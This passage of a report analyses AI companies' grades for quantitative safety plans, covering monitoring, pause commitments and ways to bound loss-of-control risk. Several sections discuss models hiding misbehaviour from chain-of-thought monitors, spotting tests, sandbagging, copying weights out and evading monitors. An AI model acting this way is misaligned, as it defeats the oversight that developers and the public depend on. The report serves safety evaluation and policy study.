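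The Institute publishes a grade for each domain, so the overall grade can be recalculated without one. The quantitative safety plan column has no grade, score or weight of its own, so the available figures put only very loose limits on its effect on the overall grade.

The empty cell lowered Anthropic's overall score by somewhere between zero and 0.5 points. The effect was zero if no reviewer would have given a different letter grade had Anthropic published a bound. It was 0.5 points if a bound would have persuaded every reviewer to give an A+, because Anthropic's average in the domain would then have risen from as low as 1.3 to 4.3, and that 3.0-point increase is divided by six in the overall score. The actual effect was probably well below 0.5 points, since reviewers had other complaints about Anthropic's strategy.

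Seeing each reviewer's grade would not narrow down how much the missing plan lowered Anthropic's score. One reviewer might think Anthropic's research deserves a C but give a D+ because there is no number, while another might skip the column where the plan would appear and give a D+ because the strategy is vague. The missing plan would have lowered the first reviewer's grade by 0.7 points and not affected the second's. An outsider would need to know what grade each reviewer would have given if that column had contained a plan.

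Comparing companies doesn't help either, because none of them has a plan. The staff made the same entry for all nine, so the column by itself can't explain why OpenAI got a D+ and Meta an F. That difference must come from the rest of the evidence, or from how reviewers combined it with the empty cell.

Anthropic received a D+ in both 2024 and July 2026, but the two grades can't be reliably compared because the grading scale, the indicators and the panel all changed in between.

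The Institute could measure the column's effect on the grades by asking the reviewers how heavily they weighed it, or by having some of them grade a sheet without the column and comparing the averages.

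## What each company had published, and why none of it counted as a quantitative plan

In July 2026, staff at the Future of Life Institute found no public quantitative safety plan at any of the nine companies, so Anthropic's D+ and Mistral's F must be based on other evidence. The staff's entries on strategy differ more between companies. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they found "no explicit strategy" for keeping AGI aligned or under control, but noted that all three had regularly updated their research and planning. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, each entry is a single sentence reporting that the staff found nothing.

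| Company | Strategy | Public plan for monitoring AI used internally | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning | Promised for models that can automate key research | 46 | D+ |
| OpenAI | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning | Yes, with a monitor already running | 28 | D+ |
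| Google DeepMind | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning | Extra safeguards if the company judges the risk unacceptable | 40 | D |
| Meta | None, but has begun to engage with the topic | Promises reports on internal use, without linking them to misalignment | 9 | F |
| xAI | None, and no sign of progress since early efforts | None | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | Has an internal strategy, unpublished | None public | 0 | F |
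| Alibaba Cloud | None | None | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek | None | None | 0 | F |
| Mistral | None | None | 0 | F |

The three companies that avoided an F produced 114 of the 127 publications. They also run mentoring or grant programmes for outside researchers, and the staff found no such programmes at the other six. Anthropic funds and mentors fellows for four months at a time. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in February 2026 to an alignment research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's own fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and one of its priorities is "robust safety guarantees". The company is therefore paying outsiders to work on something close to what the quantitative column requires.

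According to the Future of Life Institute, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of this research record and outside support. Their Ds look generous by the institute's own grading scale, which is mostly about strategy. The reviewers wrote that even these companies had "no explicit safety strategy", so the grades seem to reflect work that might one day support a strategy.

Google DeepMind had 12 more publications than OpenAI but scored lower, so more publications did not mean a better grade within this group. The Institute gives no specific reason for the difference, and the two companies' averages could be very close.

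### Anthropic

Much of Anthropic's entry comes from essays. The company's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic futures, depending on how hard alignment proves to be, and listed six areas of research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that he wanted interpretability tools that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, proposed continuous testing and overlapping safety mechanisms. Amodei's "most" could mean 60% or 99%, and detecting problems is only one step towards preventing harm.

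The staff also wrote that Anthropic had arguably become the leading driver of the race to superintelligence. They cited Mythos, which they considered the strongest model at the time, and the company's emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones.

Anthropic came closer to a bound in its Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026, which defines sabotage and loss of control. The framework sorts models into two tiers according to how autonomous they are, how well they can deceive people and how much scope they have for unsanctioned action. Both tiers are qualitative. They describe what a model could do but give no probability that it will do it or that the company will stop it.

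Such a figure would most naturally appear in one of the Risk Reports that Anthropic produces under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under version 3.2, from April 2026, at least one outside reviewer must examine a report if it covers models past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the published version omits information that matters for judging the overall level of risk. The reviewer assesses whether the information is adequate and the analysis rigorous, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. The reviewer could also check a bound if Anthropic stated one. But a report that Anthropic publishes nearly in full needs no outside reviewer, presumably because any expert can read it, although none would be required to.

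Anthropic promises an "eyes on everything" state of internal monitoring once its models pass the threshold for automating research in key domains. It would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, bad behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. It lists stricter measures, such as dividing up internal access and enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry.

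Anthropic also concedes that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and that capable systems could deceive the people relying on them. This would be a serious problem for any bound, because if a model helps to measure how often the safeguards miss its own misbehaviour, a low miss rate could mean that the model has distorted the measurement, not that the safeguards work. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but as far as the staff could find, it has not publicly explained how it would keep the measurement independent.

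### The same capability threshold, but different risks

In December 2025, a reviewer criticized Anthropic because some of its safeguards would take effect only after a model could "automate the work of junior researchers", according to the Future of Life Institute. The reviewer doubted that developers could draw out their models' abilities well enough to rely on this threshold, so a model might pass it without anyone noticing.

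Even if testers notice, crossing the threshold does not show how large the risk is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies run the same model, which has just crossed it. The model attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of every 10 million tasks. The first company gives it 1 million tasks a year, and its safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100. The second gives it 100 million tasks a year, and its safeguards miss 1 in 10. The expected number of harmful actions that get through each year is

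tasks per year × attempts per task × miss rate.

For the first company, this is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/100 = 0.001, or about a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an action each year. For the second company, which would report the same threshold, it is 100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 1/10 = 1, or about a 63% chance of at least one such action each year if the tasks are independent.

Both companies could also defend describing the risk as "very low". At the second company, a single task has only a 1 in 100 million chance of ending in a harmful action that gets past the safeguards, but over a year the company is still more likely than not to have one. A reader can't tell from the phrase alone which of the two it refers to.

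### OpenAI

OpenAI's entry has the same opening as Anthropic's, followed by a set of principles. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it now sees AGI as continuous progress rather than a single transformative moment. It lists five principles: embracing uncertainty, defence in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. According to the Future of Life Institute, the 2024 reviewers had considered OpenAI's earlier *Planning for AGI and beyond* reasonable in principle but not a plan. The newer document explains in more detail how each principle shapes the company's work, but the institute's staff still found no explicit strategy.

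OpenAI's commitment on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is more concrete. The company monitors this text for signs of misbehaviour. It argues that developers should be careful about training a model to avoid undesired reasoning, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning and still misbehave.

OpenAI told the Institute that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, had since fixed the problem, and had found "no clear evidence" that the models had become harder to monitor. The disclosure is useful because outsiders might never have learned of the error otherwise. But a search that found no clear evidence does not put an upper limit on how often a model could misbehave without its written reasoning revealing it.

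OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in force since April 2025, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect its large-scale internal use against misalignment, because a capable hacker that can work alone for long periods might succeed if it tried to copy itself out or sabotage research. The framework's appendix suggests four safeguards:

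- another AI system that supervises the agent's actions
- human approval of those actions, either by default or when the monitor raises an alarm
- reasoning that people can read and that faithfully reflects what the model is doing
- records that nobody can edit, with later searches for harmful behaviour

Each of these could lower the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds. The appendix describes them as illustrative, and the staff give no failure rate for any of them. The levels are capability thresholds, not probabilities.

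The company has already built a version of the first safeguard. A powerful reasoning model reviews the work of OpenAI's standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning and tool use, and raises an alert when an action may conflict with the user's intent or company security rules. This monitor is the best starting point in the nine entries for measuring how often safeguards fail, because it already reviews real work. The Future of Life Institute describes how the monitor operates but doesn't report how many violations it misses.

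The monitor and the $7.5 million for outside research may explain why OpenAI's grade rose from an F in July 2025 to a D+ a year later. A surge in OpenAI's own research is a less likely reason, since the staff counted 12 safety publications from the company in 2024, nine in 2025 and five in the first five months of 2026.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published the most developed account of how it might argue that an AGI is safe. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), its safety team defined AGI as a system roughly as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. It identified four kinds of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrated on the first two. It proposed two lines of defence against misalignment, one in the model itself and one in the security of the surrounding system.

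The company would then decide whether to release a model on the basis of safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team described inability cases, in which developers argue that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, and control cases, in which they argue that their safeguards would catch a misaligned model. A control case with numbers would be very close to a bound, since its central claim is about how often the safeguards would miss. But the staff describe a research agenda from the safety team, with no completed case for any particular model.

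In December 2025 the company's interpretability team moved from aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks to a "pragmatic" approach. It now judges methods by how well they perform on proxy tasks, smaller problems that stand in for the real one. The team pointed to successes, such as drawing out a model's secret goals, achieved with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The change may well be the best use of the team's time, but it leads away from a full understanding of a model's internals, which is one of the few imaginable routes to a guarantee in the strict sense.

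Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, covers misalignment with two categories, neither of which has a threshold expressed as a probability. The first is for models that can do machine-learning research, and its threshold signals a risk of severe harm. The second, stealth and situational awareness, is for models that could evade oversight or understand the situation they are in. Its threshold is lower and serves as an earlier warning.

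The framework's wording comes closest to a bound on high-risk internal use of these stealthier models. Google DeepMind promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought, if the "residual risk" would otherwise be unacceptable. Residual risk is the risk left after a company has taken its precautions, which is what a bound would limit. To call it unacceptable, someone at the company must have at least a rough idea of how much is too much. If Google DeepMind published that limit, it would have a risk threshold, but it would still need to show that its models stayed below it.

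### Meta and xAI

Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, revised in April 2026, now covers the risk of loss of control and describes two threat scenarios in which critical control mechanisms fail. It also lists wider concerns, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, but Meta makes no binding commitment to assess or reduce them. Meta promises to assess regularly whether its own use of its models could cause a catastrophe and, where appropriate, to send the authorities a summary.

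In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with the only outcome-based thresholds, which are defined by the harm that could follow. That is a step towards a bound, which must also specify a harm. But a reviewer of the 2026 framework found its "thresholds undisclosed". Outsiders who don't know a threshold cannot tell how near a model is to it, let alone how likely the harm is. The panel welcomed Meta's new interest in the subject but still gave it a failing grade. Meta had nine publications and no mentoring or grant programme, much less than the leaders had to offset the lack of a strategy.

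xAI is an interesting test of the quantitative column because it does publish numbers. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, the company set quantitative thresholds and metrics for a few critical risks, and promised to shut down a system completely if necessary while it worked out a more targeted response. The Future of Life Institute noted these thresholds in the strategy column and, in the cell beside them, wrote that it had found no quantitative safety plan.

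The two entries are consistent, because a numerical threshold on a test does not limit the risk that control or alignment fails. The staff did not credit xAI just for having figures, and other companies should expect the same treatment. Reviewers also found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI had no safety publications in the count, no public plan for internal monitoring and, according to the reviewers, no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

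### Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral

Z.ai told the Institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but has not published it, and that many uncertainties remain about the solutions. It also said that, for the AI it uses internally, it keeps all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses every interaction for abnormal activity, and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs. In December 2025, reviewers had called its monitoring relatively concrete but inadequate for "powerful scheming AI", meaning a capable system that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

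Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's press release for the December edition. Signing it doesn't show how Z.ai would control such a system if it built one. The reviewers still gave the company an F in July 2026, and considered its deference to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

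They applied the same phrase to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. In December, both companies averaged 0.00 for existential safety, which means every reviewer who graded the domain failed them, while Z.ai averaged 0.33. Reviewers wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

These four companies have an advantage over the leaders in that they all release model weights. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate versions saved during training, which help researchers see how a model develops. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve their deepest access for a few testing partners. The reviewers evidently did not think open weights made up for the lack of a plan, and in December 2025 two of them questioned whether releasing the weights of frontier models does more good than harm.

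Publishing a model's weights also makes a bound harder to write. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can assume that its monitors are switched on. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without a monitor. The company's bound would then have to rely on the model being harmless by itself, or exclude every copy that other people run.

### Weakened pause commitments

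Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each published some form of promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, but all four had weakened their promises by June 2026.

| Company | Earlier promise | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures (2023) | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
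| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but possibly relax requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold further deployment or development" (first version) | No commitment, after a second version in which a halt was only a possibility (2026) |
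| Meta | "Stop" at its Critical threshold, and "do not release" at High | "Develop with mitigations" at Critical, and "deploy with mitigations" at High (2026) |

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strict precautions by one company, regardless of its competitors, could be counterproductive. If the most careful developer stops, it argues, the less careful ones set the pace. The reviewers replied that making precautions depend on competitors encourages "a collective race to the bottom", because every company can point to another that has not stopped. They called the changes a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

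Both arguments depend on how rivals respond. If other companies would carry on regardless, a unilateral pause by Anthropic might achieve little beyond moving it out of the lead. If some of them would slow down when a leader does, dropping the promise makes everyone less safe. The grading sheet contains no evidence on this, and perhaps nobody has much.

None of these promises was a number, so losing them doesn't directly affect the quantitative column, but it does weaken the assumptions behind any future bound. Suppose OpenAI claimed that its yearly risk of losing control was below some figure, assuming that every model at the High level has the required safeguards. OpenAI may adjust those requirements if a competitor behaves recklessly, so the assumption could be relied on only while no competitor did so. OpenAI would have to commit to the safeguards or calculate a second, higher figure for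 when they are relaxed.

### The reviewers' reasons from 2024 to 2026

The main complaint has been the same in every edition. In 2024, the technical reviewers stressed that no company had an official strategy for keeping advanced AI controllable and aligned with human values, and they judged research on the problem immature and inadequate. They thought Anthropic's approach showed a good grasp of issues such as deception but was unlikely to prevent the major risks of superintelligent AI. They thought OpenAI's work on supervising AI at tasks that people struggle to check might succeed but could not yet be relied on. Only one reviewer, commenting on Anthropic, urged a move towards logical or quantitative guarantees.

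The reviewers' criticisms did not concern numbers either. In July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer called the gap between the companies' ambitions and their preparation "deeply disturbing" and wrote that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". In December, reviewers accused companies of a "foundational hypocrisy" for racing to build AGI without credible plans to prevent a catastrophe. One considered the companies' assessments of their own preparedness "suspect at best".

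The December edition criticized companies most strongly for not providing numbers, and some of this criticism appeared outside the existential safety domain. Under risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute wrote that no company had published "quantitative estimates" of the probability that the AGI it hopes to build will be critically misaligned or escape control. This demand is easier to meet than the column's, since a best guess such as "about 3%" would be enough. Stuart Russell's call for proof of a one in a hundred million annual risk, which accompanied the same edition, is much harder to meet than either.

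By July 2026 the sheet included the column, but the Institute's published summary of the reviewers' comments on existential safety does not mention the missing numbers. It covers the lack of an explicit strategy, the race towards recursive self-improvement, and doubts about the companies' technical methods. One reviewer found Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Under safety frameworks, however, reviewers objected that thresholds are rarely quantitative, so the public cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

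This makes it less likely that the empty cells determined the grades. But the staff chose which comments to publish, and a reviewer can mark a company down for something without writing about it.

The technical objections are new in this edition. The best known is "detection is not prevention", from a reviewer's criticism of interpretability as a company's main safety strategy. If an interpretability tool spots 95% of dangerous intentions, for example, the other 5% still get through, and the 95% are harmless only if someone can act on the warning in time. The reviewer also objected that interpretability addresses "most" problems, not all of them, and that it draws attention to the inside of the model and away from the setting in which people use it.

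A company could answer that detecting danger also prevents harm if the company stops the system whenever danger is detected. That is a good answer for a single action, which a monitor can block. It's less convincing when the warning is about the whole model, because the company may then need to stop developing or using it, and the leading companies have just weakened their promises to do that.

Reviewers were also sceptical about two other common methods. One dismissed chain-of-thought monitoring as untrustworthy because companies present the written reasoning as if it revealed how a model thinks. Another objected to alignment as the primary strategy, reasoning that the largest harms so far, such as suicides and cyberattacks, arguably involved models that went along with their users too readily, so alignment was working "too well". Alignment with a user can harm that user or other people,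 but the objection applies less to alignment with what developers intend.

The reviewers did not ask for numbers in any of these objections, although numbers could help address some of them. If a company showed that its detectors miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts by a model that is trying to evade them, and that its staff can always stop the attempts that are detected, it would largely address the objection to "most". The objection to recursive self-improvement would probably remain, because it concerns what companies are building as well as how they guard it.

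### What appeared after 3 June 2026

The Future of Life Institute's staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day they sent the sheets to the reviewers. In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI's statement, by Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, is dated 8 June. The Institute discusses both endorsements in the introduction to the July edition, but neither was on the reviewers' sheets.

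The endorsements of a pause restore little of what the companies had given up. A pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that everyone could verify. No company committed to pausing first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. An agreed maximum for the yearly risk of losing control of AI could serve as the trigger, but only if developers could estimate that risk well enough to know when they had exceeded it.

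Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, both published in September 2026, bear more directly on the column, but the Institute has not yet graded a company on either. System cards and safety cases don't have to include a bound on risk. A system card can report only test scores, and a safety case can rest entirely on qualitative claims. To fill its cell, OpenAI would have to state, for example, that the chance of a model escaping its test environment during a training run is below a given figure, and list the safeguards that must work for the figure to hold.

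## What a company would have to publish to state a credible bound

A company that wanted to fill its empty cell would have to decide what its number measures, find a method that produces the number, and publish enough for outsiders to check it. Finding the method is the hard part, since the other two steps mostly take care and candour. The candidate methods are testing, risk modelling, safety cases and mathematical proof. They can support narrower limits, but none yet supports a low limit on the yearly risk of losing control of a frontier model.

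### Deciding what the number measures

To state a credible bound, a company would first have to define a failure that someone could recognise afterwards from the records. "Loss of control" is too vague for that. "A model copies its weights to a computer outside the company, and staff do not find and delete the copy within a day" is specific enough, but it excludes a model that secretly sabotages research without copying itself. A narrower definition makes the bound easier to defend, but the bound then covers less of the total risk.

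Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. American rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same as the old limits added together. If an AI company showed that one route to disaster had a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and there were nine other routes just as likely, its total yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000.

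The company would also have to state the exposure, which is the period or amount of use that the number covers. Aviation counts flight-hours and nuclear power counts reactor-years. The American aviation regulator limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours, or one in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggested that 12 months might suit the business cycle, but that period would exclude harms that take several years to develop.

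The company also has to state the confidence level of its limit. Much of statistics uses 95%, which means accepting a 1 in 20 chance that the method produces a limit that is too low. That is lenient for a catastrophe, and a careful company might also give the limit at 99% confidence.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, explains why a limit on expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) doesn't work for human extinction. If the severity of extinction counts as infinite, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk, and no system can meet the limit. British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a firm must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A company that follows this rule can still publish a probability to show outsiders how much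 risk remains after the last safeguard.

Finally, the company has to list its assumptions and let others check the work. It should say what would show that each assumption no longer holds. For instance, it could state that the bound lapses if the monitor is offline for more than an hour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in outsiders whose job is to find flaws in the developer's argument. Publishing everything could be unwise, because a list of the monitor's weak spots would help attackers, and perhaps the model, get past it. A company could instead give the full analysis to a reviewer and publish only the bound, the method, the amount of evidence and the reviewer's verdict.

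### Testing

Testing can produce a bound with very little mathematics. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each test is an independent draw from the same kind of tasks. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to be a 1 in 20 fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

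The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the n tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure, so 3/n is the 95% upper limit.

With 1,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.3%, or 1 in 333. A company that runs a million tasks a year could then still expect up to 3,000 failures. With 3 million clean tests, the limit falls to one in a million per task, which sounds reassuring. But over a million tasks, a failure rate of exactly one in a million gives

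1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or a 63% chance of at least one failure in the year. After 3 million tests without a single failure, the company still could not rule out that a failure was more likely than not.

To bring the yearly chance of a failure down to 1%, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 100 million per task. Showing that would take about 300 million tests without a failure, roughly 300 times the number of real tasks. Stuart Russell's standard of one in a hundred million per year would take 300 trillion such tests.

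These calculations assume the tests found no failures. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n. If the company then retrains the model to remove the fault, it has a new model and, strictly speaking, should restart the test count. The tests must also detect failures reliably. If the grader detects only half of them, zero observed failures gives a limit of 6/n.

The same arithmetic applies to an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is about right, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a given million without a failure, so the evidence supports the claim with 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the limit is three failures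 per million miles.

#### When the tests differ from real use

All of this holds only if the tests resemble the real tasks. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve a situation that never came up in testing, such as a user giving the model an administrator's password, and the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 such cases. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the limit calculated from 3 million tests without a failure, even though the calculation was correct. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the example of conditions changing as human drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. They also argued that developers should assume such changes will happen, because powerful AI will itself create situations nobody has seen before.

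Tests also have to be independent. Running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each gives 3 million results, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the company has only about 3,000 independent tests, which support a limit of 1 in 1,000. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists independence, unbiased data and conditions that stay the same over time among the assumptions to which statistical arguments are sensitive. In the paper's own example, a system counts as acceptable because its estimated "risk score" of 0.18 is below the organisation's threshold of 0.25. That score can't serve as a bound unless the organisation also states what has an 18% chance of happening, and over what period.

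The most serious problem is a model that can tell when it is being tested. In the Volkswagen scandal, software in the cars detected laboratory tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned on full emissions controls only during those tests. A capable model could do the same. If it behaved perfectly in every test but misbehaved in 1 of 100 real tasks, it would pass all 3 million tests, and the company would publish a limit 10,000 times too low. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit without making it more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this the main reason an empirical approach struggles to rule out a deceptive model.

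A company can disguise its tests as real work or count real tasks as tests, which removes most of the difference between testing and real use. If it monitored a million tasks in a year and found no incidents, it could state an upper limit of 3 in a million on the chance of an incident in each task. But this limit relies on the monitor noticing incidents, and it doesn't account for a model that waits for a better opportunity.

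Testing works better on the safeguards, because the company doesn't have to wait for a real model to misbehave, which may be very rare. A red team (people hired to attack the company's system) or another model can stage break-in attempts, and the company can count how many the monitor misses. If the monitor catches all 3,000 staged attempts, its miss rate for attempts of that kind is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover attacks unlike any that were staged, and a capable model might think of one.

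*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) tries to combine separate warning signs into one measure of loss-of-control risk. It reports that this risk varies systematically across 13 frontier models and that capability alone cannot explain the differences. A measure like that could help a company choose between two models. To turn it into a bound, someone would still have to show how often models with a given score escape control, and there are no escapes from which to estimate that rate.

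### Risk modelling with expert estimates

When engineers can't observe a whole disaster, they break it into steps and estimate each one. The American reactor safety study of 1975 did this for nuclear accidents. The main attempt to do it for AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm. They split representative scenarios into steps and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose test scores that indicate what a model can do, ask experts how much a model with those scores would change each step, and combine the answers.

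Here is a short chain for the company above, with invented figures. The company's experts are 90% sure that each true value lies between the figures in the low and high columns.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the model to copy itself out, per year | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that the monitor misses an attempt | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that staff fail to stop a missed attempt in time | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
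| Escapes expected per year (the product) | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.4 |

The middle estimate is one escape every 500 years. The high estimate, 0.4 escapes a year, means about a one in three chance of at least one escape each year, and it is 40,000 times the low estimate. None of the three input ranges looks absurd, but each is moderately uncertain, and multiplying them makes the result very uncertain.

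Multiplying all the high values may be too pessimistic, because the experts are unlikely to have been too optimistic about every step. Modellers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each step from its range and multiplies them. If the three uncertainties are independent, and each spreads evenly in both directions on a multiplicative scale, 95% of the products are below about 0.046 escapes a year. The company could then publish a limit of roughly 1 in 22 a year.

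Independence is doubtful here, though. A model clever enough to attempt an escape in a new way is probably also better at evading the monitor and at acting before staff respond. If all three values rise together, the 95% limit goes back up to 0.4 a year. The choice between 1 in 22 and one in three thus depends on a judgement about correlation that the table does not show. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observed in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it. The number of parameter pairs to consider also grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

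#### What the first studies found

SaferAI has tried its method in most depth on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks, from phishing to espionage. Nine security experts estimated AI's effect on one of these attacks, ransomware against a smaller company, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Because such experts are scarce, and one attack model can take them up to a month of part-time work, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts.

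The language models' estimates of each step's probability were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded, and in some cases the human estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the models' estimate. The experts had trouble too, and one gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average reported wider uncertainty, as they should, but others hardly widened theirs.

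In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage from seven of the nine attacks. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, but published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagreed.

Cyberattacks are also easier to model than loss of control, because there are records of past attacks and a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no equivalent catalogue for loss of control. They also found no good way to validate models of it, because there are no past catastrophes to check them against.

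A risk model covers only the routes to disaster that someone thought of, so adding up their probabilities gives a lower limit on the total risk. Setting thresholds or showing that a system is safe requires an upper limit. A company that modelled ten ways of losing control and got 1 in 1,000 would have good grounds for saying that the risk is at least about that high, but much weaker grounds for saying that it is no higher. Murray and colleagues concede that their method gives no total-risk figure, because they gave up breadth for the detail needed to make each scenario credible. They add that sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests, would lower the estimates in every scenario at once.

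#### How far to rely on the estimates

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave general reasons for caution. AI has few past incidents, so estimates must come from models and expert judgement, which are less reliable than incident data. Rare, severe events and dangers that nobody has thought of are hard to estimate in any industry. Researchers also have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Knowledge is split, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might attack and how vulnerable society is.

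They also worried that a company would have a reason to find a lower figure if it knew that a figure above some threshold would stop a release. An uncertain method makes this easy. They suggested that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step without working out the total. In the chain above, an assessor who sees only the monitor's miss rate cannot easily push the total toward a preferred result.

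They concluded that risk estimates should inform decisions but not settle them. Capability thresholds are easier to measure, so companies should keep using them, and use risk estimates to set them. A company would estimate the level of ability at which its yearly risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and add safeguards before its models reach that level.

The argument against basing decisions on a number has held up reasonably well. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still called the field nascent. But to satisfy the Index's column, a company only has to publish a number, and Murray and colleagues make the best case for doing so. If a forecast that AI will multiply the damage from some attack by ten turns out to be wrong, people can fix the model. This works better for cybercrime, where new damage figures come out every year, than for loss of control, where the first observed case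 might leave no chance to correct the model.

Some researchers accept less precision. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert belief and update it with test results. Others use broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or more. A band such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 per year" would be a modest claim, but its upper end is still a bound if the company is prepared to defend it.

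In 2025, Max Tegmark asked companies to publish a Compton constant, an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he co-wrote, treats the supervision of a stronger AI by weaker ones as a contest and proposes using the probability that the overseers lose as the estimate. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, Compton's own limit was 3 in 100,000. The paper also notes that the risk repeats with each new superintelligent system. If each carried a 3 in 100,000 risk, a thousand of them would carry about 3%, so a company would have to publish how often it takes the risk as well as how large it is. However, the formula describes a type of oversight that companies may not use. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such oversight protocols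 in production. A company could calculate the figure for a laboratory game today, but it would need a much better argument to apply that figure to its own systems.

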